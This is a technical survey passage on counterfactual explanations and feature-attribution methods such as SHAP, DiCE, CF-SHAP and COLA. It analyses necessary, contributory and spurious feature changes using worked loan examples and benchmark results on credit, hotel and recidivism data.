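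Watson and colleagues usually draw the context from many reference cases in the data, so the cut-offs no longer apply. Their algorithm, LENS, goes through the factors from most to least preferred, for example taking smaller sets before the larger sets that contain them. It estimates each factor's sufficiency from a sample and keeps the factor if the estimate reaches a chosen threshold and no factor preferred to it has already done so. Finally, it reports what share of the cases with the outcome the kept factors cover.

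Watson and colleagues compared LENS with SHAP on 50 German credit applications and 25 emails, taking the best set of each size from one to nine features. The sets from LENS had a higher average sufficiency at every size, but LENS had an advantage because it selects sets by sufficiency and SHAP does not. The result still confirms that the features with the highest SHAP scores need not be the ones that together keep a prediction unchanged. The comparison with Anchors used 100 applications and a required sufficiency of 0.9. LENS always reached that level, while Anchors fell short on 14% of the applications. LENS has to go through all subsets of the features, so Watson and colleagues recommend it only when there are few features or when one can group them, as they did by splitting emails into parts such as sender and subject.

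### From necessity to counting changes

Mothilal and Tan introduced CF-Freq as a substitute for necessity that takes little computation. They computed it with DiCE and with WachterCF, their name for the 2017 method of Wachter and colleagues. They ran WachterCF from several random starting points to get more than one counterfactual. WachterCF has no term that rewards differences among the counterfactuals.

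An example in the paper's supplement shows the weakness of the substitute. The rule is 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ ≥ 0.5, where both features range from 0 to 1 and both equal 1 in the query.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| SHAP, median background | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| SHAP, training data as background | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| Frequency with DiCE | 0.975 | 0.967 |
| Frequency with WachterCF | 1.0 | 0.975 |

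Nearly every counterfactual changes both features, although either one is enough. Lowering x₁ below 8/9 flips the class, and so does lowering x₂ below 1/2. What each change does depends on how far it goes:

- If both features fall below these limits, both changes are contributory.
- If only one falls below its limit, that change is necessary and the other is spurious.
- If neither does but the class still flips, as with x₁ = 0.95 and x₂ = 0.6, both are necessary.

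The frequencies are the same in each case. SHAP is not a safe alternative here either. With the median background, x₂ = 1/2 and x₁ = 1 give a sum of exactly 0.5, the threshold. If the sample median of x₂ had been slightly lower, each feature would have scored 1/2.

On the real datasets, the frequencies were similar to the LIME and SHAP scores where there were few features and one dominated, as in LendingClub. In German-Credit, the correlation between DiCE's frequencies and either attribution method's scores was below 0.25 and sometimes negative. DiCE most often changed the number of existing credits and the number of people the borrower supports, which LIME ranked 13th and 18th. The two generators' frequencies also differed, and WachterCF's were closer to the LIME and SHAP scores than to DiCE's frequencies.

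Mothilal and Tan take this as a sign that less important features can also flip predictions. That is plausible, since DiCE succeeded without the top three features, but DiCE's preference for varied counterfactuals can also add changes that don't affect the prediction. Mothilal and Tan did not revert the changes, so the frequencies don't show which explanation is right. The question matters most in the hospital case, where LIME ranked demographic features low, which would make the model look fair, while DiCE changed them often. Frequent changes to a demographic feature are a reason to revert those changes and rerun the model, but not yet evidence that the model uses the feature.

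FLEX, a 2025 method by Keshtmand and colleagues, still relies on these frequencies. Their accident data contain 12,316 records from Addis Ababa with 11 categorical features, and a random forest predicts severity with 83% accuracy. DiCE most often changed driving experience, cause of accident and type of junction. SHAP ranked the same three features highest, but in a different order.

FLEX forms a group of similar inputs, or "region", from an accident and its four nearest neighbours. The correlation between regional and overall frequencies was 0.35 for a region of drivers with over ten years of experience and 0.50 for a region of drivers with less than one year.

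In the first region, 42% of the counterfactuals gave the driver less experience and predicted a milder accident. Keshtmand and colleagues find this surprising and suggest that experienced drivers may be overconfident. A more mundane possibility is that DiCE also changed another feature, and that change made the prediction milder. Running the model once on each of those 21 counterfactuals, with the driver's original experience restored, would show in how many the change in experience was necessary.

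FLEX also lets the user ignore small changes in continuous features. On 4,269 loan applications, the credit score changed in 76% of the counterfactuals, compared with 20% for the length of the loan. When Keshtmand and colleagues counted only changes above a large share of the feature's range, the credit score's frequency fell, because many of its changes were small. The size of a change doesn't show whether it was needed. For an applicant just below the cut-off, a tiny rise in credit score can be the only necessary change, and FLEX would ignore it with this threshold. Keshtmand and colleagues leave tests of necessity and sufficiency to future work.

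### Fixing a feature and measuring the loss

Sanderson, Mao and Woo (2025), in *GradCFA*, return to holding features fixed. GradCFA generates counterfactuals and scores features using gradients rather than counts. At each step of the search, it records how strongly the model's output responds to a small shift in each feature, then averages these gradients over the whole search. To check the scores, Sanderson and colleagues fix one feature at a time, generate counterfactuals again and see how much worse they are. They measure this partly by the model's confidence, the probability it gives to the desired class.

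The classifiers are neural networks with two hidden layers, of 64 and 32 neurons. These are the results for the features with the highest scores, along with debt, which has the lowest score in the credit model:

| Dataset | Confidence with all features free | Feature fixed | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit approval | 0.78 | prior default | 0.37 |
| | | income | 0.54 |
| | | debt | 0.77 |
| Obesity level | 0.76 | weight | 0.18 |
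| Fetal health | 0.79 | active vigilance | 0.24 |
| | | calm sleep | 0.45 |

The search failed to find an approved application within the allowed number of steps when prior default was fixed, but did almost as well as before with debt fixed. Counting how often each feature changes would have missed this difference. All five counterfactuals that the paper gives for one rejected applicant change both prior default and debt. They also all change age and income, if a move in income from 200.01 to 200 counts as a change. All four features therefore have a frequency of 1, but fixing age barely affects the search.

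As argued earlier, fixing a feature can in principle detect changes that are necessary in every counterfactual, but it cannot detect the other roles. If the search succeeds with debt fixed, changing debt is not necessary in every counterfactual, but in a given one it could be necessary, contributory or spurious. The applicant's debt rises in all five printed counterfactuals. Sanderson and colleagues call this counterintuitive and suggest that the model has learned something inconsistent or that other strong features compensate for the debt. The rise may also be spurious, or it may even work against approval, like the larger loan that made a guarantor necessary.

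A failed search for counterfactuals does not prove that none exist. Sanderson and colleagues report that fixing active vigilance, a behavioural state of the fetus, prevents the search from generating counterfactuals for the fetal-health model. Yet in their printed example for that model, three of the five counterfactuals leave active vigilance at its original value, and the model classes all five as normal. For that fetus, at least, changing active vigilance is not necessary.

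## Three lending and income models that compare counting with Shapley values

In the tests by Mothilal and Tan, SHAP compared each person with the median value of every feature. Shapley values divide up the difference between the model's outputs for the query and for a reference, so a different reference would have given different scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) illustrates this with a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1 in the query. If the reference is (0, 0), each feature scores 1/2. If it is (1, 0), the first feature already has its query value, so it scores 0 and the second scores 1. Both sets of scores are correct for their reference. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) treats the choice of reference data as a modelling decision that determines what the scores measure.

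Suppose a lender awards one point per 1,000 of income and two points per year that the applicant has held a bank account, and approves anyone with at least 60 points. An applicant with an income of 50,000 and a two-year-old account scores 54 points and is rejected. Because the score is the sum of the points for each feature, each feature's Shapley value is the number of points it gains or loses relative to the reference.

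| Reference | Income | Account age | Total points | Value of income | Value of account age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| average customer in the training data | 40,000 | 15 years | 70 | +10 | −26 |
| similar applicant whom the lender approves | 57,000 | 2 years | 61 | −7 | 0 |

Compared with the average customer, the applicant has a good income and a bad account age. This comparison correctly explains why the applicant has fewer points than average, but it is a poor guide to changing the decision. Another 6,000 of income would be enough for approval, as the comparison with the similar applicant suggests.

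### CF-SHAP and its tests

*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* discusses three common kinds of reference data: the whole training set, the training examples with a different true label, and those for which the model predicts a different class. All three are the same for every query. Even the last may compare someone who has a new account and no mortgage with home-owners who have banked there for decades. CF-SHAP instead chooses new reference data for each query, in three steps:

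1. It finds a set of counterfactuals. In the paper's tests, these are the 100 training examples nearest to the query that the model classifies differently, with distance measured in percentiles of each feature.
2. It calculates SHAP values with these counterfactuals as the background. The formula is the one given earlier for BIN-CF-SHAP, but with the model's numerical output in place of the predicted class.
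3. It gives each feature a "derived trend", the sign of (average value in the counterfactuals − value in the query).

The third step is necessary because a Shapley value doesn't show whether to raise or lower a feature. Two people can have similar Shapley values for a feature even when one needs to raise it and the other needs to lower it.

The tests simulate a person who sees only the k features with the highest positive scores. The person changes these features in the directions of the trends, in random proportions, until the prediction flips. The size of the change is the total number of percentile points moved. The table compares CF-SHAP with a version of SHAP that uses 100 reference examples, drawn at random from the training examples that the model classifies differently from the query. Each figure is the percentage of queries for which CF-SHAP led to a smaller change minus the percentage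 for which it led to a larger one. HELOC contains applications for credit secured on a home, and Wine Quality contains chemical measurements of wines.

| Counterfactuals per query | HELOC, k = 1 | HELOC, k = 5 | Lending Club, k = 1 | Lending Club, k = 5 | Wine Quality, k = 1 | Wine Quality, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8.6 | −31.7 | −28.0 | 8.0 | −0.4 | 8.5 |
| 10 | −1.9 | 5.3 | −14.0 | 21.6 | 9.6 | 19.1 |
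| 100 | −1.0 | 6.4 | −7.8 | 17.1 | 7.9 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | −0.7 | 3.7 | −1.2 | 7.7 | 0.7 | −37.0 |

With 10 or 100 counterfactuals, CF-SHAP usually gives advice that takes less effort to follow, except on the two credit datasets when the person may change only one feature. With a single counterfactual it does much worse. This is a problem for studying roles, because a role belongs to a change within one counterfactual.

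The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the reference data from the effect of the feature directions. CF-SHAP uses trends calculated for each query, while the other method uses one direction per feature for all queries, based on the feature's correlation with the outcome in the training data. These different directions could therefore account for some of CF-SHAP's gains and losses. The wine training set has only 3,428 examples, so 1,000 neighbours are at least 29% of all the differently classified wines. The two methods therefore take their reference data from fairly similar groups of wines, yet CF-SHAP's worst result in the table is on this dataset.

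Advice that requires only small changes in a simulation may also fail to help real users. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested eight versions of the Shapley value on 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, who reviewed 3,735 cases. One version used DiCE counterfactuals as its reference. Its scores were spread over many features and changed considerably when the input changed slightly. Compared with no explanation, this version raised the odds of a reviewer reporting higher confidence by 55% but had almost no effect on accuracy. Some of the instability may come from the fast approximation used to compute the scores, which for this version agreed with a more careful calculation on the top feature only 53% of the time.

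### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that reference data can make a score useless for learning how a model behaves near the query. Their theorems cover every attribution method with two properties:

- It is complete, meaning that the scores add up to the model's output for the query minus its average output over the reference data.
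- It is linear, meaning that if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a path from the reference to the query.

The main theorem is about someone who wants to know how the output responds when one feature moves a short distance from its query value. The person has two possible responses in mind, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls", and has to choose between them from the scores alone. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first response when it is the true one, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, each taken for the worst possible model. Whatever rule the person follows,

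specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin flip already achieves 1/2 for both, so the scores provide no improvement over guessing. The theorem needs two assumptions:

- Some of the reference data lie outside the short interval around the query's value. One training example is enough.
- The possible models include ones that behave in either of the two ways near the query and follow any simple piecewise linear function elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this. Linear models do not, and for them the scores do reveal the behaviour.

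The reason is easiest to see with one feature, whose score is f(x) minus the average of f over the reference data. Let the query be 0.1 and let the reference values be spread evenly from −1 to 1. A model that outputs 0 everywhere gives the feature a score of 0. A second model outputs 0 from −0.1 to 0.3, but its outputs elsewhere are low enough to make its average −1, so the feature scores 1 even though the two models are identical near the query. Conversely, a model that rises steeply near the query can give the feature a score of 0, the same as the constant model, if its values far from the query are chosen to make its average equal f(x).

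Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether these failures occur outside the worst cases. They first considered a simple family of models, axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution. For suitable reference data, the sign of the score wrongly indicates whether the output rises or falls at x = 1 for between a quarter and half of these models. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and moved individual features by up to 10% of their range. In almost all of these experiments, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing when used to find the direction that raises the output or the features to which the output is most sensitive. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

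The theorem does not apply directly to CF-SHAP, because the theorem fixes the reference data before varying the model, while CF-SHAP uses the model to choose its reference data. For the same reason, CF-SHAP's scores for the sum of two models generally don't equal the sums of its scores for each model, so the algorithm as a whole isn't linear. The predicted class in BIN-CF-SHAP also jumps between 0 and 1, which doesn't fit the assumption about piecewise linear functions. But lenders A and B show the same kind of failure for BIN-CF-SHAP, since their changes have equal scores but different roles.

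Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model repeatedly instead. One of their examples tests whether a 5% change in ten features can move the output by more than 1%, given that the output never changes faster than the input. About 20,000 queries detect such an effect with over 90% probability and never raise a false alarm. Reversion also queries the model repeatedly, but it needs at most 1,024 queries for ten changes because it tries only two values for each feature, one from the query being explained and one from the counterfactual.

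### Counting and Shapley values on the same queries

Albini and colleagues also tested frequency and SHAP scores on trained models in the paper that introduced the three roles. They used XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, on three datasets. Their versions of Lending Club and Adult have more features than the ones Mothilal and Tan used.

| Dataset | Features | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 23 | 73.0% |
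| Lending Club | 20 | 72.2% |
| Adult | 12 | 86.6% |

They explained 1,000 queries, again using the 100 nearest training examples with a different prediction as counterfactuals. These counterfactuals are realistic because they are real people, but they can mislead a method that counts changes. Even very similar people rarely have exactly the same income or debt, so such features change in most of the counterfactuals, whether or not the change is needed to alter the prediction. A feature with only two values stays the same by coincidence much more often. CF-Freq can therefore rank a feature highly only because it has many possible values.

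Albini and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time and measured how much the ranking of the features changed. Their measure, Kendall's tau, compares the order of every pair of features in two rankings. It is 1 if all pairs are in the same order, 0 if as many pairs agree as disagree, and −1 if all pairs are reversed.

| Modification | Scores | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| divide each counterfactual's credit among its changes | frequency | 0.97 to 0.99 |
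| make the counterfactuals maximally sparse | frequency | 0.03 to 0.77 |
| make the counterfactuals maximally sparse | SHAP-based | 0.43 to 0.84 |
| use the predicted class instead of the numerical output, ordinary counterfactuals | SHAP-based | 0.89 |
| use the predicted class instead of the numerical output, sparse counterfactuals | SHAP-based | 0.94 to 0.97 |

Normalisation has little effect because it divides all the changes in a counterfactual by the same number. If every counterfactual had the same number of changes, normalisation would not alter the ranking.

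Sparsity has the largest effect. A tau of 0.03 means that only about 51% or 52% of the pairs kept their order, ignoring ties, so the frequency rankings before and after removing superfluous changes were almost unrelated. At the lowest SHAP-based value, 0.43, about 71% of the pairs kept their order. Albini and colleagues say this difference arises because Shapley values already distinguish between the roles, so removing superfluous changes affects them less.

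That explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't account for how much the SHAP-based rankings still changed. Removing only spurious changes would not alter exact Shapley values for the predicted class. But a sparse counterfactual also leaves out contributory changes. In the six-feature example, change 2 scores 3/12 and change 3 scores 1/12. If the search keeps {1, 3, 4}, change 2 drops to 0 and change 3 rises to 1/3, which reverses their order. This happens because the search picks one of several ways to flip the prediction, and the scores then reflect only that one.

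The last two rows of the table compare CF-SHAP with BIN-CF-SHAP. In a maximally sparse counterfactual, reverting any change moves the model's output back across the decision threshold. Albini and colleagues suggest that the numerical output then behaves more like the predicted class, so the two scores become more similar.

They repeated the comparison with four other measures of agreement and got broadly the same results. On two of these measures, the methods also appeared to agree more on the top three features than on the top ten.

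### Four measures of quality

Different rankings can be equally useful, so Albini and colleagues also evaluated the scores themselves. Two of their measures adapt the necessity and sufficiency tests of 2021, and the other two come from the CF-SHAP paper:

- Necessity is the percentage of attempts that give a valid counterfactual when only the k top-ranked features may change.
- Sufficiency is the percentage that fail to give one when every feature except those k may change.
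- Counterfactual-ability measures how often the advice derived from a score is cheaper to follow than the advice from ordinary SHAP.
- Plausibility measures how often the resulting input lies closer to its five nearest neighbours in the data than the one from ordinary SHAP.

The SHAP-based scores hardly differed from one another on any of these measures. They differed most in plausibility on Lending Club, and Albini and colleagues point out that sparsity can make counterfactuals less realistic. The frequency scores differed substantially from one another. Albini and colleagues conclude that, without a sparsity constraint, counting changes is an unsafe way to learn which features the model uses.

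The results support this warning about counting. They are weaker evidence that Shapley values identify the roles, because SHAP-based rankings performed about equally well even when the tau between them was as low as 0.43. We evidently can't use these measures to tell which ranking describes the roles correctly. The two families of scores also overlap, since by the equivalence theorem normalised counting and BIN-CF-SHAP are the same score when the counterfactuals are maximally sparse. Albini and colleagues plot that score only once. The sparsity of the counterfactuals therefore matters at least as much as the choice between counting and Shapley values.

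The experiment did not compare the scores with the true role of each change, which would have been a direct test. Finding the necessary changes would have taken few model queries. HELOC has 23 features, so reverting each change in 100 counterfactuals takes at most 2,300 queries. Albini and colleagues estimated the BIN-CF-SHAP values with KernelSHAP, which samples combinations of features. With 10,000 samples and 100 counterfactuals, this can take a million queries for a single explanation.

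These values were also approximate. Adult's 12 features have only 4,096 combinations, which 10,000 samples could cover completely, but HELOC's 23 features have about 8.4 million. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues note that such sampling introduces both random error and bias. An estimate can therefore give a spurious change a small non-zero score, and a reader can't tell from a small score alone whether the change is spurious or contributory.

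### Averaging over several counterfactuals

Even exact values would not have given the roles, because each score was an average over 100 counterfactuals. Two are enough to show the problem. The first loan rule requires an income of at least 40,000 and either savings of at least 10,000 or no defaults. The applicant has an income of 30,000, savings of 5,000 and one default, and a generator returns these two counterfactuals:

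| Counterfactual | Income | Savings | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 45,000 | 12,000 | 1 |
| second | 45,000 | 8,000 | 0 |

As in the earlier discussion of this applicant, the savings change is necessary in the first counterfactual and spurious in the second. The scores for each counterfactual and their averages are:

| | Income | Savings | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIN-CF-SHAP, first counterfactual | 1/2 (necessary) | 1/2 (necessary) | 0 (unchanged) |
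| BIN-CF-SHAP, second counterfactual | 1/2 (necessary) | 0 (spurious) | 1/2 (necessary) |
| BIN-CF-SHAP, average | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Normalised CF-Freq, average | 5/12 | 5/12 | 2/12 |
| CF-Freq | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

BIN-CF-SHAP does better than counting here. Both frequency scores rank savings equal to income because they count the spurious rise to 8,000 in full. But BIN-CF-SHAP gives savings and defaults the same average, 1/4, even though their roles differ. Clearing the default was necessary in the only counterfactual that did so, while the savings change was necessary in one counterfactual and spurious in the other. Change 2 in the six-feature rule also scores 1/4, and it is contributory.

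The ranking can also be misleading. If the generator returns the first counterfactual twice and the second once, savings average 1/3 and defaults 1/6. Savings now rank higher, even though one of the three savings changes had no effect and clearing the default was necessary whenever it occurred. Within each of these counterfactuals, every necessary change scores higher than every other change, as it must in a monotone case, but the averages need not preserve that order.

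With 100 counterfactuals, a feature could score 0.01 because it flips the decision on its own in one of them and has no effect in the other 99, or because it makes a small contribution in all of them. If some cases are not monotone, positive and negative scores can cancel, so a feature that matters in many counterfactuals can average 0.

A more informative summary for the applicant above would be that the savings change is necessary in one of two counterfactuals and spurious in the other. It would also need the amounts, since savings of 12,000 complete the approval and savings of 8,000 do not. CF-SHAP's derived trend for savings is +1, which gives the direction of the change but not the amount.

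## Removing unneeded changes from credit, hotel and recidivism counterfactuals

Albini and colleagues removed unneeded changes from their counterfactuals to compare scores. Someone who receives a counterfactual as advice has a more practical reason to want such changes removed, because making them would waste effort.

### How COLA prunes a group of counterfactuals

You, Bian and Cao (2024), in *Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations*, use Shapley values to decide which changes to keep. Their method, COLA, works on a group of queries at once. In the version of February 2026, it has five steps:

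1. **Generate.** Any generator produces counterfactuals for the group. Some generators return one for each query, while others return a set for the whole group without indicating which counterfactual belongs to which person.
2. **Match.** COLA pairs queries with counterfactuals by optimal transport, which minimises the total squared distance between them. If two applicants earn 30,000 and 50,000 and two counterfactuals have incomes of 45,000 and 70,000, the lower incomes go together and so do the higher ones. In thousands, the total is 15² + 20² = 625, compared with 40² + 5² = 1,625 for the opposite pairing. A query can also have several partial matches, each with a probability.
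3. **Score.** COLA computes the Shapley values of each query's features with the matched counterfactuals as reference data. You and colleagues call these scores p-SHAP. CF-SHAP instead uses the counterfactuals generated for that query.
4. **Choose.** It takes the absolute values of all the scores in the group, rescales them to add up to 1, and uses them as probabilities for drawing C changes. The budget C covers the whole group, so one person may get five changes and another none.
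5. **Rebuild.** Each chosen feature takes its value from the best-matched counterfactual or from a weighted average of several. All other features keep their query values.

In the loan example, the Shapley values for the predicted class were 2/3 for income, 1/6 each for savings and defaults, and 0 for age. If COLA used these scores and could make only two changes, it would never choose age. It would choose income and one of the other two in 14 out of 15 draws, which is enough for approval. Otherwise it would choose savings and defaults, and the bank would still reject the application. COLA doesn't rerun the model to catch such cases.

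Taking absolute values can also cause mistakes. For the lender that approved high-income applicants if the loan was small or had a guarantor, the counterfactual raised the income, enlarged the loan and added a guarantor. These changes had Shapley values of 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3. The higher income would have been enough by itself, but with a budget of one change, COLA would choose it with probability only 5/8. It would choose the larger loan with probability 1/8, despite its negative score.

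You and colleagues support the matching step with a theorem. If the model's output never changes faster than L times the input, the distance between the queries' present outputs and the target outputs is at most

L × √(average squared distance between matched inputs).

Optimal transport makes this bound as small as possible. But the bound applies to the queries before COLA changes anything, so it doesn't show which changes are safe to drop. That evidence comes from the experiments.

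### Results on four datasets

The tests used five generators and 12 types of model on the German Credit, HELOC, Hotel Bookings and COMPAS datasets. Hotel Bookings contains hotel reservations, and COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants, used to predict whether they will reoffend. Each result is an average over four randomly selected combinations of generator and model, with 100 runs of each. The number of original changes in the table is calculated by dividing the number kept by the share kept.

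| Dataset | Features | Original changes | Kept for 80% effect | Kept for full effect | Share kept for full effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 9 | about 7 | 1.70 | 3.13 | 45% |
| Hotel Bookings | 29 | about 17 | 2.50 | 4.44 | 26% |
| COMPAS | 15 | about 8 | 1.25 | 2.45 | 30% |
| HELOC | 23 | about 17 | 2.35 | 7.75 | 45% |

The effect is a property of the group:

effect = 1 − D(f(z), y\*) / D(f(x), y\*).

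Here f(x) is the model's outputs for the queries, f(z) its outputs after pruning, and y\* its outputs for the original counterfactuals. D is the optimal-transport distance between two sets of outputs. You et al. give the example of four unregistered users of a shopping site. One plan changes four values and gets the first and third users to register. Another changes two values and gets the second and fourth to register. Both plans have an effect of 50%, but they help different users.

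An 80% effect leaves one person in five with the old prediction if the outputs are class labels, and may leave everyone with it if they are probabilities. Suppose the model gives every applicant 0.20, approves at 0.50, and gives every original counterfactual 0.55. If pruning leaves everyone at 0.48, the average gap to the target shrinks from 0.35 to 0.07, which is an 80% effect, but no one is approved. A full effect is safer because D is zero only if the two sets of outputs coincide. Everyone's prediction has then flipped, provided the original counterfactuals were all valid.

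Going from 80% to 100% of the effect more than triples the number of changes on HELOC and nearly doubles it on the other datasets. A method with a shared budget of changes can reach 80% by leaving out the people who need the most changes.

The results also limit how many changes could have been necessary. In a monotone case, every sufficient set contains all the necessary changes. If this holds for German Credit and everyone's prediction flipped, at most 3.13 of the roughly seven changes were necessary on average. We can't conclude that the other four or so were spurious, because pruning can remove contributory changes too.

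You et al. compared p-SHAP with four alternatives, none of which reached the full effect on any dataset. Two used the training data as the reference for the Shapley values. The other two used the counterfactuals, either weighting them equally or matching them to queries at random. Random matching came close to p-SHAP at the 80% level on HELOC, with 2.73 changes to p-SHAP's 2.35.

Three of the alternatives also inserted different values from COLA's when rebuilding the inputs, so their failures could be due to either the scores or the values. The fourth took its scores from the training data but inserted the same matched values as COLA. For an 80% effect, it needed 5.29 changes on German Credit, compared with COLA's 1.70, and 8.55 on Hotel Bookings, compared with 2.50. The reference data for the scores therefore affect how many changes are needed even when the inserted values are the same,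 as the earlier comparison of an applicant with the average customer suggested.

### The exact optimum and a second set of results

Choosing the best changes within a budget is NP-hard in general, so You and colleagues computed the exact optimum only for German Credit. Nine features give 512 combinations of old and new values per person. A solver chose one combination for each person so that the group's average output came as close as possible to the target. COLA was nearly optimal for counterfactuals from DiCE, but it fell short of the optimum for counterfactuals taken from the nearest neighbours in the data.

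This benchmark is even more lenient than the effect above because it considers only the average output, so one person's output can overshoot and make up for another's that falls short. The model's outputs for all 512 combinations would also have been enough to determine the role of every change, but You and colleagues used them only to find the optimum.

*xai-cola* (Zhu and You, 2026) presents a software library that implements COLA. Most of the reductions it reports are much smaller. The table shows the percentage of changes removed. Entries are blank for generators that need gradients, which the logistic regression software did not provide.

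| Generator | German Credit, logistic regression | German Credit, neural network | COMPAS, logistic regression | COMPAS, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | – | 10.4% | – | 13.8% |
| DiCE | 24.9% | 12.0% | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| GLOBE-CE | 9.2% | 8.4% | 14.4% | 10.0% |
| DisCount | – | 30.3% | – | 45.3% |

Nine of the 12 reductions are below 15%. In the earlier tests, COLA removed 55% of the changes on German Credit and 70% on COMPAS while keeping the full effect.

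Several differences in setup could explain this. Zhu and You point out that they score the original features, whereas the earlier work scored encoded columns. With one-hot encoding, a feature with five categories becomes five yes-or-no columns, and switching categories changes two of them. Encoding probably isn't the whole explanation, because You and colleagues saw little difference between one-hot encoding and a simpler scheme with one column per feature.

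The generators and models also differ from those in the earlier tests, which included nearest-neighbour counterfactuals with many coincidental differences. DiCE already trims its own changes, so less may remain to remove. The largest reductions are for DisCount, which moves a whole group towards a target distribution rather than minimising each person's changes. Zhu and You don't isolate any of these causes. They describe the method as preserving validity but report no validity rates with the reductions, so it is unclear whether their pruning met a stricter standard than the earlier effect measure.

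### Reverting one change at a time

A simpler way to prune is the single pass of reversions described for the six-feature rule, which keeps every reversion that leaves the counterfactual valid. *PAR* (Sabu, S and Krishnan, 2026) uses this pass as the last stage of a generator that looks for likely inputs among accepted people. It goes through the changed features in order of the size of the change, and can also reject a reversion that would make the input too unlikely.

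As in the six-feature example, the order can decide which changes survive. In the loan example, age always goes and income always stays, but savings and defaults can replace each other:

| Order of attempts | Changes removed | Changes kept |
|---|---|---|
| savings, defaults, age, income | savings, age | income, defaults |
| defaults, savings, age, income | defaults, age | income, savings |
| income, age, savings, defaults | age, savings | income, defaults |

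Whichever of the two changes comes first is removed, and the other then becomes necessary and has to stay. Both have a Shapley value of 1/6, so the choice between them can be based on the applicant's preferences instead. If the applicant can repay the default but cannot save another 7,000, the savings change should be reverted first.

If a case is not monotone, one pass may not remove every unneeded change. In the earlier example of the lender and the guarantor, a pass that starts with the guarantor can't revert that change, because the lender requires one for the larger loan. The pass then reverts the loan, so the guarantor is no longer needed, but it doesn't test the guarantor again. A second pass removes the guarantor and leaves only the higher income.

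One pass of plain reversion takes about seven model queries per person for German Credit and 17 for HELOC. It also checks each person's own prediction, which COLA does not do. You and colleagues did not compare COLA with plain reversion, so their results don't show whether using Shapley values leads to fewer changes.

COLA has an advantage over reversion when a generator returns counterfactuals for a whole group, because reversion requires each counterfactual to be matched to its query. The two methods could be combined by using optimal transport to find the pairs and reversion to remove the unneeded changes.

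### Starting with as few changes as possible

The sparse variant of *FASTER-CE* tries to leave only one changed feature, which can take more than removing unneeded changes. It searches in a compressed representation of the data, so the result often differs from the query in several features. If resetting all but one of them makes the result invalid, the program varies the remaining feature at random until the prediction flips or the search ends without success. The sparse variant was slower than the other two variants and was the only method in the comparison whose validity fell below 100%.

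For one person in the Adult data, any one of three changes raised the predicted income above $50,000: a doctorate, a capital gain of $99,985, or a working week of 76 hours instead of 40. Each change is necessary in its own counterfactual, although the person needs only one of them. Another variant returned a doctorate together with a white-collar job. The doctorate was enough by itself, so the job change was not necessary there. It could be contributory or spurious, depending on whether it would also have been enough alone.

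Sun and colleagues call the two counts in their credit example the Sparse Explanation Value (SEV). SEV⁻ is the fewest switches needed to flip the prediction when moving from the query towards a reference, usually the average member of the other class. SEV⁺ is the fewest needed when moving from the reference towards the query.

If we treat the reference as the counterfactual, SEV⁻ is the size of the smallest sufficient set, and SEV⁺ is the smallest number of changes that must be reverted to make the counterfactual invalid. An SEV⁺ of 1 means that at least one change is necessary. For German Credit, the average SEV⁺ was 1.00 for two logistic regression models, 1.04 for a neural network and 1.10 for boosted trees, so at least one change was necessary for almost every applicant these models classed as positive. The average SEV⁻ ranged from 1.29 to 1.74, so a few changes were usually enough to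 flip the prediction.

The search tries all single switches first, then all pairs, and so on, so it finds the smallest set whether or not the case is monotone. It is fast when that set is small. Its median time was about 0.014 seconds for German Credit, compared with 0.27 seconds for DiCE. The search's median time rose to 0.16 seconds for HELOC, where SEV⁻ averaged about four.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether attribution scores could replace this search. On a seven-feature version of COMPAS, they switched features to their reference values in order of SHAP or LIME score until the prediction flipped. They had to switch about half of the features on average, more than with SEV⁻.

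Some sufficient sets contain features that a person cannot change. When Sun and colleagues barred changes to age and sex on COMPAS, 34% of the queries for a linear classifier had no explanation left, because every sufficient set contained age or sex. Retraining the classifier to favour short explanations without these features reduced this share to about 3% and accuracy from 0.68 to 0.65.

### What pruning can cost in realism

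Albini and colleagues describe the choice between sparse and plausible counterfactuals as one between explanations that are "true to the model" and "true to the data". Reverting a spurious change may make an explanation less true to the data, but not less true to the model.

The reference used for SEV can create the same problem. Sun, Wang and Rudin (2024), in *Improving Decision Sparsity*, give the example of a 21-year-old whose loan would be approved if a 3-year credit history became a 15-year one. This changes only one feature, but it implies that the applicant had credit at the age of six. To avoid such cases, they keep switching features to the reference values after the prediction has flipped, until the input lies where data are common. The method deliberately adds the kind of change that COLA tries to remove, and in a monotone case none of these extra changes is necessary.

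Sun, Wang and Rudin also use several references instead of one, so that each query has a closer reference, and allow a reference to shift slightly. For one HELOC applicant, that shift reduced the number of changes from three to two. The number of changes therefore depends on the reference as well as the model.

Recent figures show that sparse counterfactuals are not always less realistic. Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos (2026), in *FCx*, compare their own generator with ten others. These are some of the results for the Adult data:

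| Generator | Features changed | Valid | Local outlier factor | Satisfies the age rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | 2.10 | 74% | 2.21 | 22% |
| DiCE | 3.47 | 94% | 1.03 | 12% |
| FCx | 4.68 | 100% | 1.11 | 75% |
| C-CHVAE | 6.25 | 100% | 16.14 | 48% |

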